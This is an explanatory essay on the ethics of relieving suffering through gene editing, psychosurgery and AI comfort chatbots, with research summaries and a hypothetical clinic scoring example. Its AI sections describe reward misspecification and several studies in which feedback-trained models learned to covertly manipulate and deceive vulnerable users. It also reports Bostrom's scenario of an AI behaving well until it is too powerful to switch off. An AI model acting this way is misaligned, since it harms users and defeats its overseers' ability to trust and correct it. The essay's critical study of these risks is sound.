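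Some virtues may depend on suffering more directly. Salvo's *Could Avoiding All Suffering Be Bad for Us?*, written from a Christian point of view, warns that people who avoid all suffering can never be brave or noble. Someone who feels no fear probably does not need courage to run into a burning house. Losing the chance to be brave is a real loss, but it is hardly a reason to keep people afraid, just as the great courage nurses showed during smallpox epidemics is no reason to bring the disease back.

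### Choosing for yourself and choosing for a child

An adult who wanted to be more like Cameron could weigh these losses herself. If the treatment were a drug, she could try it for a month, then stop and decide whether to resume it.

Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA, so the edit affects every cell in the child's body and can pass to the child's descendants. Using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy is illegal in many countries. But if Cameron's temperament has to start developing before birth, germline editing may be the only way to reproduce it, and parents would have to decide.

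Pearce thinks that once parents have this option, leaving a child able to suffer is also a choice. He has a point, since nobody consents to ordinary genes either, and parents who leave an embryo unaltered know that their child will sometimes be miserable. The child's lack of consent therefore cannot settle whether to intervene. Parents would have to judge what is best for the child, as they do when a baby needs surgery.

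On present evidence, the parents should not edit their child's genes. She might turn out like Cameron, but she might instead turn out like the UK Biobank carriers and have run the risks of editing for nothing. She might also injure herself as often as the children with the NTRK1 form. Her later contentment would not show that her parents had chosen well, because she would have no other life to compare hers with. Parents may also have their own interest in editing, because a baby who never cries is easier to look after, though she is also easier to neglect.

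Parents should normally wait and let the child decide when she grows up. The best argument for letting them choose is that she can't make the choice later if the change works only before birth. But some kinds of painlessness may be achievable after birth. Mckenzie and colleagues report that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, can partly reverse the insensitivity in people with the SCN9A form. If a drug can partly restore pain in adults born without it, another might be able to reduce suffering in adults born with the usual amount, and researchers should look for such a drug first.

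Parents would have a stronger case for a more limited edit. Suppose a family carried a gene that caused decades of unbearable pain, and doctors could correct it while leaving the child with an ordinary ability to feel hurt, afraid and sad. She would lose very little that she might later want back.

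## How could a machine told to reduce distress go wrong?

A doctor who treats distress usually has other aims too, such as keeping the patient alive, able to work and free to complain about the treatment. Someone who told an artificial intelligence (AI) system to reduce distress might leave those aims out because they seem too obvious to mention. Two well-known thought experiments describe what could happen next. Neither is a forecast, and in both the machine has far more power over people than any existing system.

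### The humanoids and the electrodes

Jack Williamson imagined such a machine in his story *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding*, 1947). Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer free service under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over driving because it is dangerous, and then much else. Later they remove the novels from the house of a salesman called Underhill because the books are about unhappy people, and his wife ends up in tears.

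Sledge, who invented the humanoids, has learned that they used "brain surgery, drugs, and hypnosis" on many men who stayed unhappy. One man who came to kill Sledge woke from an operation with a silly grin, whispering that he liked the humanoids. When Sledge's own attempt to destroy them fails, he collapses. The humanoids say they cannot help him unless he gives up his exemption from their care, and he agrees while gasping for breath. The next day his head is bandaged, and he admires whoever built the humanoids, with no memory that he did. The humanoids claim to have removed a brain tumour. On the way home, the terrified Underhill says that he is perfectly happy and that they won't have to operate on him.

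Williamson was writing when lobotomy was becoming common in American hospitals, and Sledge resembles Freeman's contented patients. Sledge agreed, but he did not give informed consent, since nobody mentioned brain surgery and he needed help to breathe. Underhill is as distressed as before, but the robots have given him a reason to hide it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a shorter example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to illustrate what he called perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary, describes this as a system doing what people ask in an unforeseen and destructive way. A commentary from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, recounts the example. Programmers tell a system to make people smile, so it paralyses their faces in a permanent smile. If they forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that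 controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leaves the current on.

The frozen smile suppresses only the signs of distress, whereas people with the electrodes would probably feel wonderful and say so.

### What does the score leave out?

A machine could make this kind of mistake without the humanoids' power. Suppose a clinic uses a system to manage the care of 100 patients with long-term pain, and judges the system by the patients' weekly ratings of their own distress, from 0 to 10. The average rating is 8. The system can arrange treatment for the causes, comfort patients in conversation, prescribe a drug that dulls their feelings, or silence complaints, for example by cutting the medication of anyone who reports a bad week. The numbers in this example are invented.

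| Action | Fall in reported distress | Fall in actual distress | Change in daily functioning | Patients who had refused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the causes | 3 | 3 | +2 | 0 |
| Comfort patients | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dull their feelings | 6 | 6 | −2 | 40 |
| Silence complaints | 7 | 0 | −1 | Nobody asked them |

If only reported distress counts, silencing complaints scores highest with 7 points, followed by dulling (6), treating the causes (3) and comforting (2). The clinic would record its best results ever, but its patients would be as distressed as before.

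A better measure of distress would solve only part of the problem. If the clinic could measure distress perfectly, silencing complaints would fall to last place with 0 points, but dulling would take first place with 6. The drug does relieve distress, and the score doesn't count the drug's harms.

Suppose the clinic therefore adds daily functioning to the score, meaning how well patients can work, see friends and look after themselves. Treating the causes now scores 5, dulling 4, comforting 2 and silencing −1. This is probably the order the clinic wanted, but treating the causes leads by only one point. If the clinic's questionnaire detected only a quarter of the drug's harm to functioning, dulling would score 5.5 and rank first again. That could easily happen, since the tests researchers gave psychosurgery patients may also have missed subtle emotional losses.

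The clinic also has to account for the 40 refusals, and it might deduct 3 points whenever the system overrides one. Take a woman who refused the drug and whose pain has no treatable cause. Comforting her scores 2 and drugging her scores 4 minus 3, or 1, so the system comforts her. But if a better drug raises the 4 to a 6, drugging her scores 3 and the system overrides her refusal. To prevent this, the clinic would have to take the drug off the list of options for anyone who has refused it, however well it scores. Sledge made a similar mistake. He had ordered the humanoids never to interfere with his freedom, but this order ranked below the Prime Directive, so they ignored it once he threatened the directive.

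### Which of a person's preferences should count?

If the clinic instead told the system to do whatever patients prefer, that would not solve the problem if the system could change what they prefer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a formal model.

The usual model of a system that makes decisions is a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a number. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues make the reward also depend on the person's state of mind, θ, and let the system's actions change θ. A person may then value the same step differently at different times, so the designer has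 to decide which θ to use when evaluating a step.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would at first rate seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories score as follows.

| Who judges | Total for three rounds | What the system does |
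|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (θ₀ throughout) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is at each moment (θ₀, then θ₁, then θ₂) | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Converts him |
| Bob as he is at the end (θ₃ throughout) | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Converts him |

Judging by final preferences gives a system the most freedom to change people, because it ignores their earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging them to eat well. Alice goes on eating badly and is truly satisfied. Her distress has gone, but the health problem behind it has not. (Doctors who rely on a patient's later gratitude face the same difficulty.)

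If the person living through each moment rates it, a long period of contentment can outweigh a brief objection, even though letting that person judge seems fairer. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the unchanged one ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will have an incentive to change her. Suppose a patient rates a forced brain operation at −1,000 and afterwards rates every day one point higher than she would have without it. The higher ratings would offset the −1,000 after 1,000 days, or just under three years.

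A system that plans only a short way ahead would not operate on her, but it might do other harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait.

Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage this thinking, even if he would have come to question it without the chatbot. Serving initial preferences can even mean making someone miserable. Another of their characters, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A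 system that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone which judge is right. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories, the system offers a depressed patient therapy sessions that she dreads at first (−100) and later values (+100). The table would be the same, but most people would now hope that somebody persuades her to go. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on facts about the situation that the mathematics leaves out.

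They compare eight possible objectives and find a defect in each. The most cautious one allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case this rules out everything except doing nothing. It would also rule out treating a depressed woman who thinks she deserves to suffer, because in that state of mind she would rate treatment below doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes the test, even when it leaves a patient in pain.

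### Can a rule separate good influence from bad?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes of preference, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. This seems right for the clinic's patients. A woman who comes to want the dulling drug after reading about it may have learned something, while one who wants it only because she is already taking it may not have, and a form that records only what they want would not show the difference.

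Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following the cautious rule would often mean doing nothing, even though influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable. They would let systems influence people within limits. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as a craving for cigarettes and a commitment to staying healthy. Another concerns how strongly people would reject what happened to them, judged by the preferences they end up with.

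A patient with severe emotional blunting could pass both tests. She may approve of everything that happened, and she has little inner conflict if she no longer wants anything much. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring conflict by how differently each layer would distribute a person's choices among the possible actions. Someone indifferent among all the actions at every layer would score zero. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, which might catch this case. But the limit would have to be loose enough to allow successful treatment for depression, which shifts preferences a great deal.

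The problem also arises for whole populations, whose values change from one generation to the next, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses. If nearly everyone used the same system for comfort, researchers would struggle to find people whose preferences it had not influenced, so they could not easily tell how it had changed everyone else's.

### What do models learn from approval?

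Developers already train chatbots partly on people's approval. After a language model has learned to predict text, people commonly compare pairs of its answers. A second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with this second model. Carroll and colleagues liken this to judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has had its effect on them. An answer can earn a high rating by being useful, but also by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake.

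In an experiment now mainly of historical interest, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

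The users were simulated and the models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots manipulate people. But they show that training on approval can produce manipulation that nobody intended and that may be hard to find. An inspector who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable 2%.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges in which it could distort a user's beliefs or take over her moral judgements and personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them in these ways. The researchers, some of whom work for Claude's developer, Anthropic, also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful,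 honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user. The researchers acknowledge that some people may like being told what to do, and users who rate conversations may not be typical. Still, a developer who relied on those ratings alone would be training the chatbot towards disempowering its users.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that current training methods favour immediate relief over lasting well-being. People feel comfort at once and can rate it, but developers can see much less easily whether months of it leave people better or worse at handling their emotions. In the imaginary clinic, treating the causes of pain might take three months and hurt at first, while comforting earns its 2 points on the first evening. If patients rated the system after every conversation,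 it would learn to keep comforting them, and they might never get the treatment that would have helped more.

They base their argument on a review of other people's research, and they accept that training is only one of several causes of the harms they describe. They also explain that the problem is hard to fix because studies that follow people for months are difficult to run on a large scale, and because a chatbot's effects are hard to separate from everything else in a person's life.

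Recommender systems choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. The companies that run them moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value, but mostly defined this as whether users kept coming back. That would be a particularly bad measure of whether a machine had relieved distress, because a patient who recovers may have no reason to return.

### Don't capable models know what people mean by relief?

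Bostrom's electrode example may seem out of date. Present-day language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they can distinguish a request for help with feeling happier from a request for brain surgery. Their designers do not have to list every forbidden method in advance. This is a good reply to the worry that a machine would follow its instructions too literally. IEET notes that some critics were already objecting in 2014 that the worry assumed a kind of AI that nobody had to build.

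Bostrom argued that a system might understand what its programmers meant but, if its goal was simply to make people happy, would "care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to switch off. If he is right, good behaviour no longer counts as evidence of safety, since a dangerous system would behave well too. This makes it hard to say how likely such a system is, though it does not make the argument wrong.

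The experiment by Williams and Carroll supports a more modest version of Bostrom's point. Their models could evidently distinguish vulnerable users from the rest, and they behaved properly with the other 98%. A better understanding of people would have made them better at selecting users to manipulate. Similarly, the humanoids needed a fair understanding of Underhill to invent a brain tumour as their excuse. Whether a system uses its understanding for people's benefit depends on what its training rewards.

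Understanding a person also cannot settle disagreements about what relief should consist of. Synofzik understood exactly what his patient meant by asking to be a little happier, and still refused to turn up the current. An assistant that understood Alice perfectly would still have to choose between her earlier instruction to refuse her junk food and her current request for a burger. If its developers leave that choice to user ratings, the current request will win, because Alice gives the rating while she wants the burger.

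## Which medical limits apply to AI systems that comfort people?

Chatbots can change how people feel, and many people use them for that. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% used AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, for emotional or mental health support. Researchers have begun to test such systems much as they would test a drug.

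### Do chatbots relieve distress?

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In the trial, 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used Therabot or joined a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). The Therabot group got daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression and 31% in people with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in people at high risk of an eating disorder (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025).

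These figures measure change since the start of the study, and some people would have improved anyway. But people with each condition improved significantly more than those on the waiting list. Staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. At that rate of 28 interventions for 106 users, a million similar users would need about 260,000. Michael Heinz, who led the study, says no such system is ready to treat people without supervision.

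A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting no help. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that therefore also included human help. It assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list. On a scale from 0 to 21, average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 in the Kai group and rose from about 7.5 to about 8.7 in both other groups. More than half of the resulting difference between Kai and the other groups therefore came from the other students getting worse. Kai may have protected its users during a stressful few months, but group therapy did no better than waiting, so Kai's advantage over it does not show that Kai is as good as an effective therapist. Kai also reduced depression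 compared with the waiting list, though not clearly compared with group therapy.

The other recent trials had less impressive results. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) compared weekly feedback from a human therapist with weekly feedback from an AI system, whose messages a psychologist checked, during a nine-week online course. Symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the trial stopped at 263 of a planned 480 people, too few to rule out that the AI feedback was meaningfully worse. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no help at all in 185 adults, and found no significant differences in depression or anxiety.

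Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment. After six weeks, students with the app felt more positive and less lonely than students on a waiting list, but they were no less depressed, anxious or angry. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

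*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a modest reduction in depression and no significant effect on anxiety. However, eight of the ten chatbots selected from prewritten replies, so the result is of little use for judging current systems. Together, the trials make it likely that a chatbot built for therapy and monitored by clinicians can relieve mild or moderate depression for some weeks. They are much weaker evidence about general assistants and companions, which most people use without a clinician.

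### What happens to people who rely on them?

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger study of ordinary use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also saw less of other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

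People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures. But the participants chose how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to the chatbot more.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about cause in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became somewhat less lonely and met more people in person, and was still less lonely two weeks after it started using AI again. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Without it, some asked other people for help, so even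 an assistant that never tries to comfort anyone may leave its users with less company.

This fits the Flourish results if what matters is whether a system encourages people to seek each other out or replaces human contact. Other studies conflict on whether companions help as much as people do. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study in which companions relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, partly because users felt heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which texting daily with a randomly assigned student helped more than texting with a companion, though the students had met briefly beforehand.

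Severe dependence seems rare, but even a rare problem affects many people when a system has hundreds of millions of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of people using ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With about 700 million weekly users, that is roughly a million people. Another 0.07%, or about 490,000, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused either problem, and people who are already unwell tend to use AI more.

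Some harms may be too gradual for the user to report. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as affectively safe to the extent that it does no harm through its relationship to human emotion. Harm here includes weakening people's control over their own emotional lives, even if those people don't notice. Ifländer and colleagues are particularly concerned about "affective self-alienation", in which months of interaction reshape a person's emotional responses until they reflect the system more than her own history and values. Because emotions direct attention, she may stop noticing the things she has stopped caring about. No trial has shown that this happens, and the usual questionnaires on depression and loneliness would probably not detect it.

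### Seven tests from medicine

A careful doctor changes how a patient feels only when there is a real need, and only after trying less intrusive help and getting consent. She uses no more treatment than relief requires, prefers treatments she can undo, and lets independent colleagues check her judgement. She also makes sure the treatment is for the patient's benefit, not someone else's.

To see how these tests might apply to a chatbot, suppose the care home where Nadia works owes her months of overtime pay. She lies awake, furious, and talks to the chatbot about it.

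| Test | Permissible | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| Real need | Responding when she says she can't sleep | Telling her she sounds depressed so that she will keep talking |
| Less intrusive help first | Helping her work out what she is owed and write to her manager | Working on her feelings without mentioning that she could claim the money |
| Proportionality | Teaching her a breathing exercise, then letting her go to bed | Raising new worries once she is calm, to prolong the conversation |
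| Consent beforehand | Offering to help her feel less bitter, and dropping the idea if she says no | Covertly dulling her anger by steering her away from the subject every night |
| Reversibility | Letting her pause or leave whenever she likes | Saying that it will be lonely when she tries to delete it |
| Independent review | Passing a suicidal message to a clinician, as she was told it would | Deciding that her anger is an illness and treating it for months with nobody checking |
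| Benefit to her | Calming her before a meeting so that she can argue her case | Calming her on her employer's behalf so that she drops the case |

The breathing exercise and the covert steering might both leave Nadia calmer. The exercise is a skill she can use when she wants to sleep and ignore when she wants to be angry, and she still knows that her employer owes her money. The steering works only if she doesn't notice it, and it removes justified anger that might have led her to get her wages.

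A chatbot can usually take a person's word that they need comfort. Doctors require more than a patient's word before they operate or sedate, because a mistake would do so much harm, but listening to someone who turns out to be only slightly upset does little harm. It would be worse for a system to persuade people that they have needs it can then meet.

The test of less intrusive help is hard to apply here, because talking is already milder than nearly anything a doctor could prescribe. Requiring Nadia to ring a friend first at three in the morning would be unreasonable, and Therabot's users also turned to it more at times such as the middle of the night. The assistant should instead be required to deal with the cause of her distress where it can, and to make it easier for her to see her friends the next day.

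Proportionality depends more on the course of the whole relationship than on any one reply. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, point out that the same sympathetic sentence may console one user, trap a second and strengthen a third's delusion. They want systems to fit their empathy to the situation and reject the idea that less empathy is always safer. Hours of use don't reliably measure excess. Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others and improved more, whereas heavy users in Fang and colleagues' study ended up lonelier. If Nadia's conversations are getting longer, it matters whether she is seeing more or less of other people.

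### What counts as consent to a conversation?

A chatbot should not need written consent to offer ordinary comfort, just as a friend does not. Nadia consents by asking for comfort, and she can withdraw her consent by changing the subject. That is enough as long as she can see what the assistant is trying to do.

An assistant should ask for a user's explicit consent when it has an aim she could not see or would not expect. If it plans to spend three months trying to make her less quick to anger, it should say so at the start, agree with her on what would count as going too far, and ask again later. She can approve the plan but not every step, as with closed-loop stimulation.

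People can consent to some deception, as in a study by Hlynsson and colleagues. Participants agreed beforehand that they might be misled, and the researchers then misled some of them about whether a human or an AI system had written their feedback. An ethics authority had approved this, and the researchers offered to tell participants the truth afterwards, though only about 20% wanted to know. A company that secretly passed off its chatbot as a therapist would have none of these safeguards. There is also no good evidence that such a lie would help people. Participants expected human help to be more credible, but their beliefs about who had written the feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms.

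### Can people just stop?

Chatbots are in one sense among the most reversible treatments, because users can close the app, but some people find it hard to stop and others lose a companion without choosing to. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites research on an online community whose members grieved when a company replaced the version of the model they were attached to. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects of such disruptions vary with the companion's design and the circumstances of the loss. A company that encourages people to form attachments should therefore warn them before it changes or withdraws the product.

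Closing the app may not undo affective self-alienation either. A planned break could be one way to check for it, much as doctors sometimes interrupt sedation to ask a patient how she is. Nadia could go without the assistant for two weeks and see whether she feels differently about her job. Most people in Zhao and colleagues' trial were not relying on AI for comfort, so the trial does not show that a break would be safe for someone who is suicidal and has nobody else to talk to. A person in that situation would need another source of support first.

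### Who checks, and who benefits?

A doctor's colleagues may notice when something is wrong, but most chatbot conversations are seen by no one else. Some systems involve clinicians. Kai uses an algorithm to flag messages that suggest acute distress, and licensed clinicians review them. In the Swedish trial, a psychologist read every AI message before sending it and never changed one. The messages may all have been good, but people also tend to accept what a machine gives them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

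No company could have a clinician read every message from hundreds of millions of users, and most users would not want that. Reading single messages would also miss harm that builds up over months. Independent review therefore makes more sense for the product than for each conversation. Outside researchers could follow a sample of consenting users for a year, ask people close to those users whether the users had changed, and publish the results even if the company disliked them.

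The test of who benefits matters even more for chatbots than for most medicine, because the company may earn more the longer people talk, whether or not it helps them. Scoring a system on reported distress doesn't solve this problem, because an employer could buy a "wellness" assistant that lowers workers' reported distress and also serves the employer by reducing complaints about pay.

Comforting one person can also harm others. Ifländer and colleagues cite evidence that flattering chatbots make users surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up. Nadia's sister may then lose her relationship with Nadia because of conversations she took no part in. Doctors rarely have to consider such harm when they treat pain, so AI systems need a limit that medicine does not supply. An AI system should not make a user feel better by misrepresenting the people in her life.

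### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The strictest medical rules exist because a surgical lesion is permanent and the patient cannot resist its effects. People can disagree with a chatbot, ignore it or ask someone else for a second opinion, so requiring three doctors to approve a conversation would make no sense. But a chatbot can deceive people, so protecting them depends more on honesty than it does in surgery.

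A doctor also has duties to a particular patient and can lose her licence for neglecting them. A chatbot has no licence, so any duty has to fall on the company behind it, which may never have promised to look after anyone's health.

The difference in reach is even larger. Freeman operated on only a few thousand patients, whereas a company can change how its assistant comforts hundreds of millions of people with one update. The effect on each person will usually be tiny by comparison. But if an update makes people slightly less willing to complain about unpaid wages, it affects every user at once, and nobody can detect the change from a single conversation. Doctors make different mistakes, so a patient can find a better doctor. This is a reason to demand much better evidence than the mildness of talk would suggest before a company changes how its system handles distress.

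### The cost of withholding comfort

A company could avoid all these problems by making its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings, but that would also do harm. Nearly three-quarters of the people using Therabot were getting no other treatment, and the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found that people valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgemental, and for letting them talk without feeling like a burden. These reasons don't always justify avoiding other people, but a man who has already rung his brother twice this week may need to talk a third time.

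Xu and colleagues give three arguments against refusing everyone. AI companions have supported isolated people, including students who reported that one had eased their suicidal thoughts. People whom a well-run service turns away may go to one with no safeguards. A cold answer can also hurt someone whose distress comes partly from not being believed. The evidence about suicidal thoughts is weak because it relies on users' own accounts, but even a small real effect would outweigh a good deal of mild over-reliance.

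They also criticise rules that apply only to listed groups, such as older people or those with a diagnosis. A 78-year-old widower with heart failure would be on several lists, and a system that applied the strictest rule from each might refuse to talk to him about his wife. A healthy woman of 40 whose husband left last week would be on none of them. They want systems to respond to signs in the conversation, such as growing isolation, but they still treat age as a reason for extra caution because a child may show no sign of the harm that matters most.

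### What developers and lawmakers require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The model should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. This approach protects Nadia well if she tells the assistant to leave her anger alone. The approach is less clear about what the model should do if she asks it to soothe her every night and never mentions the money again.

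Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and lets Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation, which would rule out the covert steering. The appeal to reflection is weaker, because months of comfort may have shaped the person's judgment, as treatment can shape a patient's later gratitude. Neither document provides independent review, since each company writes its own rules and trains its own models to follow them.

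Some American states restrict the use of AI in mental health care. Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy and barred them from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts what companies do with users' data.

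Under the Illinois law, nobody could offer Therabot to the public as a therapist, even though researchers have tested it in a randomised trial with staff on call. Yet a general assistant that does not present itself as therapy can apparently keep comforting people every night without such a trial or staff on call. Utah's approach seems better for someone like Nadia, because she would know what she is talking to and could keep using it.

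Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act's preamble says that the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for example on explicit consent.

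European law protects Nadia's choices better than it protects her feelings. Her assistant might well violate the ban if it deceived her into giving up several months' wages. But if she had already decided not to claim the money and the assistant only made her stop minding, the ban would probably not apply, because her decision would be the same.

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology comes closer to protecting feelings directly. In it, UNESCO asks governments to safeguard mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require informed consent for technology that reads or alters the nervous system. The recommendation is not binding, and it mainly covers devices and the data they collect. An employer who used a chatbot to dull Nadia's anger probably would not be acting against it, although one who used a headset to do so would be.
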